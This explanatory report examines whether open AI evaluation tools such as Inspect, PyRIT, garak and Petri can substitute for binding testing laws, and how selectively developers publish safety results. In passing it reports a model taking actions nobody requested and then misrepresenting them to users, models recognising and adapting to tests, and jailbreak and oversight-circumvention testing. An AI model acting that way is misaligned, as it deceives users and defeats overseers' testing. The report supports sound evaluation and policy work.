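# Whether open-source evaluation tools can substitute for binding AI testing requirements

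## What are open evaluation tools, and what would a binding test be?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm, for instance by helping someone make a poison, breaking into a computer network or deceiving its user. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers test their own models (first-party evaluation), and government institutes, universities and nonprofits test models made by others (third-party evaluation). Developers usually publish each model with a model card, a document that includes test results (long versions are often called system cards). Where no law governs the card's contents, the developer chooses what to include, which leaves room for selective reporting, the practice of publishing only some results so that the published set misleads.

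Governments, laboratories and volunteers now give away software for testing AI systems, along with advice on how to run the tests well. If anyone can download a good test, a legislature might reasonably wonder whether it still needs to require developers to run one. The answer depends on what the free software and advice do and what a law would add.

Open evaluation tools come in three kinds. One kind, the evaluation harness, is software that feeds test items to a model, records the answers and scores them. An example is *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released in May 2024 and now develops with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. It includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with models from over 20 providers.

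A red-teaming toolkit automates attempts to make a model behave harmfully, so its developer can find weaknesses before release. Microsoft's *PyRIT* runs both repeatable scans from the command line and longer attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's own red team credits the toolkit with a major shift away from fully manual probing, but concedes that there are so many possible attacks that adequate coverage is hard to reach. Help Net Security's *PyRIT* article warns against treating it as a replacement for human red teamers.

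A guidance document is published, non-binding advice on how to test or manage risk. One example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), produced jointly by nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It explains to third-party evaluators how to choose, set up, run and debug a test. Much of it builds on a draft that the US standards agency, NIST, released for voluntary adoption in January 2026 and described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's document does not cover red teaming, tests of AI agents that act over many steps, or human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do something better than a web search would. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no advice on which scores should cause concern.

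### One test, from dataset to log

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* catalogue includes tests for this, such as StrongREJECT, which uses 324 items to measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training). A simpler home-made version with 100 requests is enough to show how such a test works.

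The tester starts with a dataset, typically a table with two columns. The "input" column holds the prompt, such as a request for help forging a prescription. The "target" column holds either the ideal answer or guidance for the grader. For the forgery request, the guidance is that the model should decline and give no usable detail.

A solver then produces an answer for each row. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. More elaborate ones add instructions, let the model use tools inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), or allow several attempts. Most of the elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, happens at this step. The same 100 rows can measure how the chatbot responds to plain requests if the tester uses the simplest solver, or how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards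 if the solver wraps each request in a jailbreak.

The scorer then grades the model's answers. For a multiple-choice question it only has to compare letters, but refusals come in free text, so the tester will probably use a second model to grade them. Unless the tester names another grader, Inspect's built-in model-graded scorer uses the model under test to grade its own answers. The International Network recommends checking any automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

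Finally, Inspect writes a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, the log records the model's name, the settings, and every prompt, reply and score, and is saved by default on the tester's own machine. The tester can change a score later, for example after finding a bug in the grader, and the software keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason for the change. One command runs the whole test, and the tester can run the same 100 requests on a competitor's chatbot by changing the model's name in that command.

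### What 92 refusals out of 100 show

Say the chatbot refuses 92 of the 100. With so few items the true rate could differ noticeably from 92%, and a careful tester reports an interval. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 86.7% to 97.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it on small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and when a model gets every item right the textbook interval shrinks to nothing, as if the result were certain. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

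[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 85.0% to 95.9%. Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) support using this interval. It contained the true value about 95% of the time with 15 to 100 items, while a standard t-interval did so 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. Even if the chatbot had refused all 100 requests, the Wilson interval would run from 96.3% to 100%, which still allows for one harmful answer in every 27 requests.

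The interval accounts only for sampling error, assuming the 100 requests are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. It does not account for grading errors, such as mistaking a polite preamble for a refusal. It also applies only to that pool, so even a narrow interval from 100 requests about fraud is no evidence about how a model handles requests about pathogens.

The average also doesn't show which eight requests the chatbot answered. They might be for rude limericks or for nerve agent recipes, and the score would be 92% either way. Nor does it show whether the chatbot always answers those eight and never the others, or has an 8% chance of answering any request on each try. In the second case, a person who asked for the same thing 20 times would have about an 81% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.92²⁰), assuming the tries are independent. Only repeated trials on each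 item can separate the two cases, and the International Network advises running them.

Even a useless chatbot that refuses every request would have a 100% refusal rate. Some tests guard against this. Princeton's *AgentHarm Benchmark* page describes one that pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart, so needless refusals count against the model.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is probably being tested, a recognition called evaluation awareness. Anthropic, which released a toolkit of alignment tests called Petri in October 2025, acknowledges that a model can often deduce from artificial details that it is in a test, and that the researcher then no longer sees how it behaves in general. An add-on to Petri makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment. Inspect users can scan their logs for signs of evaluation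 awareness, but the International Network cautions that a model may be aware of a test without putting it into words.

The eight harmful answers in the log prove that the model can fail in this way, while the 92 refusals are much weaker evidence that it is safe. The software also doesn't determine whether a 92% refusal rate is good enough to release the model.

### From free software to a legal duty

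Free tools are at one end of a range of ways to get developers to test. These ways differ in who can act when a developer does not test.

| Instrument | What a developer has to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Free tool | Nothing; the software is there to use | Nobody |
| Guidance document | Nothing; the advice is there to follow | Nobody, unless a contract or a law refers to it |
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no law enforces | Whatever the company promised | Nobody in law; critics, customers and staff can apply pressure |
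| Disclosure law | Publish or report its safety practices, with no particular test prescribed | The authority or court that the law empowers, for failures to disclose |
| Binding testing requirement | Test the model or system, or face a penalty | The authority or court that the law empowers, for failures to test |

The British experience shows how little a public body can do when developers break a promise to allow testing. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reports a parliamentary committee's finding that the UK institute could not get access to some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. The committee had no penalty to call for, so it asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. In October 2025, when asked about making such tests mandatory, a UK minister wrote that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration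 with leading AI developers". *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) puts the number of models tested since November 2023 at over 30. That is a substantial programme, but the figure doesn't show how many models the institute wanted to test and could not.

Disclosure laws and testing requirements are easy to confuse because both can bring penalties. A developer that truthfully reported running no tests for biological hazards would comply with a pure disclosure law but violate a testing requirement that covered those hazards.

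### What a substitute would have to do

A testing requirement is meant to ensure five things: developers or outside testers test every model the law covers, the tests cover the hazards that matter, testers have enough access and put in enough effort, developers disclose bad results, and bad results have consequences. Free tools would be a full substitute if giving them to developers, without imposing a legal duty, achieved all five about as reliably as a law would. The comparison has to be with laws as they work in practice, since a statute can also name the wrong hazards or go unenforced.

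Software could in principle provide much of the coverage. Inspect's catalogue includes Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model can circumvent oversight, and WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But the International Network warns that automation leads evaluators to favour what a machine can score easily. It also notes that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it should, and that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. That privacy conflicts with letting anyone download the test. Software also cannot replace the human participants that uplift studies need.

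Evaluation software makes thorough testing easier, but it doesn't give testers access to a model. A harness makes it easy to give a model tools, many attempts and a realistic task, though somebody still has to decide to spend the time and computing power. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, but only once it has been released. Before then, and at any time for a closed model, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them test.

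Open evaluation tools also help somewhat with disclosure, because an outsider could use a complete log to check a published score line by line. But the log is first saved in the tester's own folder, and the tester decides whether to share it.

Software can lower the cost of testing every model, but it cannot make a company run a test or act on the result. A company could build a test into its release process so that a bad score blocks the launch, which would give the test some of the force of a law. However, the same company would set the passing score and could turn off the block whenever it became inconvenient.

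### A strong claim and a weak one

People who hope open tools can substitute for regulation may be making either a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that tools make the law unnecessary because, once good tests are free, developers will test for the right hazards, disclose what they find and act on it. On the weak claim, tools do only some of what the law would otherwise have to do, leaving less for the legislature to require.

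Official statements about Inspect tend to fall somewhere between the two. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* said the software would make it easier for a wide range of groups to develop evaluations, which is a claim about convenience. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, goes further and describes the release as "leading to better safety testing and the development of more secure models". The entry records no use cases, and the OECD does not vet the tools it lists, so this is a prediction rather than a finding. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), an article on a European Commission site, is closest to the weak claim. It suggests that open tools could make it easier to comply with the EU's AI Act, which assumes that the legal requirements exist.

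The strong claim is easier to refute than the weak one. It requires all five things to happen without compulsion, so a lasting gap in any one of them among developers who have the tools would make it false. The weak claim can be true despite several gaps, but it could still be false, for example, if the only developers who use the tools are those who would have tested anyway, or if a respectable score on an easy, free test reduces the pressure on a company to run a harder one.

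## Who uses the open tools?

The UK institute's Inspect gets millions of downloads a month, and two other open tools have more than 10,000 stars each on GitHub. The organisations that name themselves as users are mostly government institutes, research nonprofits and safety teams at large developers that already test AI. The tools have clearly succeeded among testers, but this is weaker evidence that free tools lead developers to test, because these organisations might well have tested anyway.

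Some evidence of adoption is worth much more than the rest. The table ranks five kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub | Somebody found the project interesting enough to click a button |
| Downloads | A person or a machine fetched the software |
| Code contributions | Somebody knew the tool well enough to change it |
| Named use in a model card | The developer states that it ran the tool on a particular model |
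| Published results with logs | Outsiders can check which test ran, with what settings, and what the model answered |

An organisation's public statement that it uses a tool is stronger evidence of use than a code contribution, but weaker than a model card. It establishes that the organisation uses the tool regularly, but usually not on which models.

### Stars and downloads

Several websites count GitHub stars and downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Inspect's star count below comes from Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*, its download count from pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, and its contributor count from the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a June 2026 post. The figures for Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests that run on Inspect, come from PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. Those for the general-purpose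 harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, come from Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, and those for garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models, come from HelloGitHub.

| Tool | Stars | Contributors | Downloads in 30 days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 2,170 | over 240 | 3.69 million | June 2026; downloads mid-2026 |
| Inspect Evals | 687 | – | 455,800 | 2026 |
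| lm-evaluation-harness | 14,500 | 460 | – | 22 November 2026 |
| garak | 10,300 | 165 | – | early December 2026 |
| Microsoft's PyRIT | 4,500 | 117 (February) | 80,000 | 30 September 2026 |

The tools rank differently by downloads than by stars, which people can give a project without installing it. Inspect has about 46 times as many downloads as PyRIT but fewer than half as many stars. EleutherAI's harness has the most stars, and it gained 55 more in a week of November 2026 when nobody added any code to it.

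Inspect is growing by both measures. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* recorded 1,281 stars and 1.94 million monthly downloads in about September 2025, and monthly downloads nearly doubled to 3.69 million within a year. But many of those downloads are automated. Programmers often set up servers to reinstall all their software whenever the code changes, and pepy.tech counts these downloads too. Its breakdown by version implies roughly 24 million downloads in one quarter, more than twice the total expected at 3.69 million a month. The number of human users rarely changes that fast, but a few large automated jobs starting or stopping could easily cause such a difference.

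Mirror sites, which copy all of PyPI for security or availability, can inflate the numbers further. According to PyPI Stats, they fetch each new version of every package, so downloads jump on release days. Inspect had reached 128 versions by about September 2025.

Download counts can also miss most of a tool's users. PyPI Stats shows 31 downloads in a month for NVIDIA's repackaged version of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), Stanford's evaluation harness. That figure leaves out everyone who installs Stanford's own package or reads the leaderboards Stanford produces with it.

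Even a perfect count of downloads would not show what share of AI developers test their models. A start-up's servers might reinstall Inspect every time a programmer changes its customer-service chatbot, to check that the chatbot still gets the refund policy right. With 40 changes a day on ten machines, the firm would generate 12,000 downloads in a 30-day month, and about 300 such firms would account for all of Inspect's monthly downloads. A large laboratory that downloaded Inspect once, kept an internal copy and tested whether six new models could help with biological weapons would add only one download.

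The download count can't be used to work out what share of released models developers tested for safety, because it includes neither the number tested nor the number released. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to search the underlying records by package, date and installing program, but those records cannot show which model, if any, somebody later tested.

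People who do run tests may also be testing something other than safety. The catalogue on the AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* site has about 110 entries, of which 23 are listed under safeguards, scheming and bias. Another ten are under cybersecurity, and a few safety tests are under other headings. Most of the rest measure coding, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The example commands in Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the collection's installation page, run a set of school science questions.

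### Contributors and named users

More people are also contributing code to Inspect, which takes more effort than downloading it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire, who created Inspect, counted over 50 contributors in November 2024, including other AI safety institutes and frontier laboratories. By about September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 155 people and accounts that had proposed changes, but three accounts, two of them apparently Allaire's, had made 1,000 of the 1,613 proposals.

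Contributor counts also vary by source. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* lists 99 contributors to garak, while HelloGitHub lists 165. People can also contribute to a tool without using it to test a model for release. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), the Inspect Evals team organised volunteers into five-week cohorts that turned tests from research papers into working code.

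Contributor numbers could also fall while use keeps rising, because the rules for contributing can change. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports that the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, containing over 200 tasks, and that its maintainers could no longer ensure quality and compatibility in a single package. On 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now host a test themselves and submit a short file that points to it. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance.

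Statements by named users are more informative. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months, dropped its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks, built its own open-source testing platform on Inspect. The AI Security Institute says other governments' institutions have adopted Inspect too, though it doesn't name them. The institute's list of extensions also includes tools from two companies. The chip company Groq built one for benchmarking, and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, built one for running tests on Hugging Face's own hardware.

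Inspect Evals has a similar set of users. Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that then ran the collection, listed the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as users in a September 2025 funding appeal. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the collection's public code.

The appeal also described how people used the tests. Some studied evaluation awareness or measured how much elicitation improved a model's score. Others ran a familiar test to check that their equipment worked before a testing exercise, or to make sense of an odd result from another test. These uses help a testing institute, but when CAISI or METR runs a public test, it may not use the result to judge whether a model is safe.

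Named users of the other tools are a more mixed group. The nonprofit EleutherAI reports on its *lm-eval 0.4.12* page that hundreds of papers have used its harness and that dozens of organisations use it internally, including NVIDIA and Cohere. The list still includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023, so part of the list describes past use. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports hands-on tests of how well the tool handles AI agents. NVIDIA claims on its *garak* home page that many firms have built successful products on the scanner, but it names none of them.

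### Open tools in model cards

NVIDIA's model card for one of its open-weight models lists garak among the tools used for the safety evaluation, along with three other named tests and NVIDIA's own datasets on child safety and dehumanisation. Use for safety is the kind that matters here, but the list does not show which of garak's many attacks NVIDIA ran or how hard it tried.

NVIDIA gives far more detail about its capability tests. It used its open-source NeMo Evaluator to collect all the benchmark results for Nemotron 3 Super, including those for translation and very long texts, and published the settings. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published recipes that give the prompts, software environment and scoring rules for each benchmark. An outsider can use these recipes to repeat a test, but unlike full logs, they don't show what the model originally answered.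 For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA names six benchmarks that its open tools did not yet support. It ran those with the benchmarks' official code or with internal software that it plans to release later.

Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case among closed models. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model, the auditor, stages a scenario for the model under test, and another grades the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's main alignment test remains private, though. An online summary titled *Petri* describes version 2.0, which Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, as a smaller public tool in the style of the company's internal audit. To compare Claude with competitors' models, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and grader models from three.

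Developers use other tools to test for other hazards. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports cybersecurity results from internal evaluations and cites METR's outside testing of how much the models speed up AI research. Since METR relies on Inspect, a system card can include findings produced with an open tool even when the developer credits only the tester. Counting the tools named in model cards would therefore miss some use of open tools.

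In these safety examples, the developer built the tool it names. NVIDIA backs garak and uses it on its own models, and Anthropic developed Petri while it was already auditing Claude. Microsoft's use of PyRIT follows the same pattern. Companies that already wanted to test their models seem to have written software to do it and then given the software away. The claim that free tools can replace a law requires that the tools lead companies to test. A much better example would be a developer that had published no safety tests, had no part in making the tools, and began testing its models after one became free.

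### Who follows the guidance?

It is harder to observe who uses guidance than who uses software. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, groups the work of managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't prescribe a particular test for every model, and NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows it. A company could appoint a risk committee, write a list of hazards and truthfully report that it uses the framework without testing anything.

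A survey that asks firms whether they follow the framework therefore measures only how they describe themselves. The company with the committee would answer yes, and so would one that attacks every model for weeks before release. To observe what firms do, an outsider would have to see a test plan, a report or a log, and then check that the firm tested the model it released.

NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, has at least one documented use, as the basis for much of the International Network's advice to evaluators. This shows that another group writing guidance has adopted the draft, but it doesn't show whether developers have changed their tests as a result.

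### The best case for free tools

Free tools have changed how existing testers work, though they may not have led many others to start testing. Most obviously, governments and laboratories can now use the same methods. Anthropic built Petri on the UK institute's Inspect, as The Decoder reported. According to the tool's launch post, *Petri*, the institute then used an early version in its own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had used similar auditing agents in a joint exercise with OpenAI. The institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. When a state tester and a company run the same software, they can compare results directly and argue about the model instead of the set-up, but both will miss any problems that the shared method fails to detect.

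In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the nonprofit Apollo Research argues that the more testers use one framework, the more each gains from the others' work, because they can swap tests in a common format and spend less time on infrastructure.

Free tools also make it easier to start testing. Apollo reckoned some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. Generality Labs estimates that most tests in Inspect Evals need only half a gigabyte of free memory, although some need 32 gigabytes. It also estimates that 100 gigabytes of disk space should be enough for the whole collection. A student with a decent laptop and an account with a model provider can run many of the tests.

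Serious testing needs much more than a harness, and the UK institute has started to give that away as well. Its Engineering Playbook, published on AI Security Institute's blog on 18 June 2026, describes the systems it built over two years, with links to the code where that is public. The playbook has five parts:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework, including tests of agents.
- Isolate explains how to contain a model while it runs untrusted code, with stronger containment for riskier work.
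- Connect deals with the link to model providers, so an organisation can audit its calls and control its spending.
- Run describes the researcher's working environment: the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

A small team can use one of the five parts and ignore the others. A government could use all five as a plan for its own institute, but it would still have to obtain the supercomputer the plan calls for.

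The tools are free to users because others fund them, and that funding can be precarious. As of September 2025, Arcadia Impact had requested funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff on Inspect Evals, but its funding covered 1.2. Individual grantmakers supplied the extra $50,000 it needed to get through November. UK and US government testers were relying on the collection at the time. One of the grantmakers said a large funder should be giving it hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

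Finally, free tools let outsiders test a company's models without asking the company. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 scenarios on each of a range of models, including its competitors'. It ran each scenario with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and had three models from different companies grade every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would take actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned.

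Anyone with ordinary paid access to the models could repeat the exercise, so it is a real check on developers' claims about models already on sale, but not about models still inside the company. Readers may also wonder about a comparison in which a developer grades its rivals and its own model ties for first place. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Anthropic had passed Petri to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the tool independent of any laboratory so that others would regard its results as neutral.

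## Which safety results do developers publish when they may choose?

Developers publish far more results about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. For seven leading models of 2025, they reported 36 of 63 possible results on well-known capability tests, but only 5 of 63 on well-known tests of safety, fairness and accuracy. Companies also run tests without publishing the results, so a missing result doesn't prove that a developer skipped the test. Where no law governs a model card, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer skipped a test or withheld the result.

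### Blank cells in the AI Index

The counts come from two tables in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. One table lists nine capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The other lists nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, including BBQ for social bias, StrongREJECT for resistance to jailbreaks and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. A tick means the developer reported a result for that model.

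| Model | Capability tests reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI tests reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

That leaves 27 empty cells for capabilities and 58 for responsible AI. Four of the seven models have no responsible-AI result at all.

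Price can't explain many of these blanks, because most developers haven't published scores on StrongREJECT or MakeMePay, which are both free. StrongREJECT can be run in Inspect, but GPT-5.2 is the only one of the seven models with a reported score. MakeMePay, which tests whether a model can talk someone into handing over money, is in OpenAI's own public code repository, but OpenAI didn't report a score for GPT-5.2, possibly because it considered the test out of date.

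The tables somewhat exaggerate the gap. Developers already treat the nine capability tests as a shared standard, but no set of safety tests is equally settled, so a developer that used safety tests other than those listed gets no ticks. Grok 4.1's column is blank, for example, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes its documentation as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks (those from knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). Stanford HAI acknowledges that laboratories run internal safety tests but says they rarely disclose them through a common set of benchmarks. The tables are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't compare models on safety, but much weaker evidence of how many safety results developers publish in total.

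### How much did transparency really fall?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose on topics such as training data, risks and usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Changes in how the index was compiled explain much of that fall.

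Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Several of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers used public information to write reports for six other companies, and those scored about half as high as the reports companies wrote themselves. Some of that difference is probably because secretive companies declined to take part.

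Judging by the published scores, changes in the list of companies also lowered the average. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The newcomers pulled the overall average down by about 8.5 points, or half the total fall, and the departure of companies that had scored well in 2024 lowered it by about another 3. The nine companies' own average fell by only 5 or 6 points, and some of that could be due to the stricter questions.

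Seven of the nine companies scored lower, but by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The other two improved, Writer by 16 points and IBM by 31 to reach 95, the highest score in the index's history. Some companies plainly withdrew information. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. So there was some real decline, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates it, and much of the index has nothing to do with safety tests.

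In the 2025 figures, 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Nine listed the risks they had considered, so at least five of them named risks without publishing test results for them at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability scores more often because these help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose its developer to lawsuits.

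### What 186 release reports contain

The largest study of the question, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers many more models. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely by third parties, 17 entirely by developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

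The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each topic for detail:

- 0 if the report contained no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
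- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of how the developer got it
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers scored an average of 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations on each topic, so they were unlikely to find papers with nothing to report. A developer that published excellent tests on two of the seven topics and nothing on the rest would score 3 twice and 0 five times, an average of 0.86. An academic paper with the same two tests would average 3 if only the topics it set out to cover were counted.

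The gap remained large on every topic in a regression that controlled for features such as the year and the type of organisation. Developers' odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times lower, depending on the topic. But the regression doesn't correct the problem with the search, so the comparison is stronger evidence of how little developers report than of how much better third parties are.

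This can't explain the low developer scores, because the researchers collected release reports whether or not they contained any evaluations. Those scores have also fallen over time. The table combines the study's quarterly averages into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
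| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The decline was uneven. The overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, which had only 11 models. Part of the longer decline could also come from new developers that never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

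Outsiders can make up for some of this, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But they can't measure the electricity a company used in training or find out what it paid its data labellers unless the company provides the figures. Only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour.

### Why developers run evaluations

To understand these numbers, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, from a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another cited regulation, compliance and the wish to understand a risk before deciding whether to accept it.

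Reputation affected which topics developers reported on. They covered sensitive content most consistently, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear of embarrassment from toxic output. One company made bias a lower priority because of the political climate. An interviewee said companies report nothing on their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

Other interviewees described practical obstacles that better free tools might remove. One said that good evaluations did not exist for most of the seven topics and that designing new ones took a lot of time, and wanted a high-quality framework and automated tools. Another said their nonprofit lacked the staff to do the work.

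These two kinds of explanation have different implications for policy. If a developer doesn't test for privacy leaks because it has no reliable method, a good open tool could change that. But many developers already knew how to report environmental costs in 2022, and reporting has since become much rarer. A free tool won't help much with results that a company can produce but would prefer not to publish. One nonprofit interviewee thought better reporting would require legislation. Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't establish how common each reason is, but they show that both exist.

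### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also excluded joint evaluations with the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, because these covered subjects outside the seven topics. A developer could therefore publish a long account of its biosecurity tests and still score close to zero in their study.

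*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison of seven companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They include a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon and a test of whether it could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use. Anthropic's account of these evaluations is 16 pages long. The comparison lists no biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

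Even the more forthcoming companies left gaps. In its November 2025 update, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with running its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the company ran no evaluations for chemical risk. Outsiders can spot this omission because Anthropic describes the rest of its testing in detail.

xAI has since published results in this area too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. This is the company with a blank column in the AI Index and a joint-lowest score of 14 in the transparency index. Its record looks very different depending on which tests a researcher counts.

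### Open-weight developers

The evidence is mixed on whether developers that release their model weights are also open about test results. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. On the five indicators about risk, IBM earned every point, DeepSeek and Meta earned one each, and Alibaba earned none.

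Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing needs and performance on standard metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, so safety results could be hard to find.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific content. However, the researchers identified this content largely by keyword search, which can count a general warning that a model "may generate harmful content" even if it reports no test. They found that many safety sections relied on such warnings and did not describe how the developer had tested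 the model or how it had failed.

A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance language its card contained, while who developed it mattered a good deal. If users were rewarding developers for safety information, we would expect at least some relationship between that information and downloads.

Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of a separate set of 50 models, both open and closed. Leading laboratories got about 80% of the available points and most other providers less than 60%. The largest gap was in tests for deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Because the scoring was automated and measured only completeness, a thorough account of a poor test could still score well.

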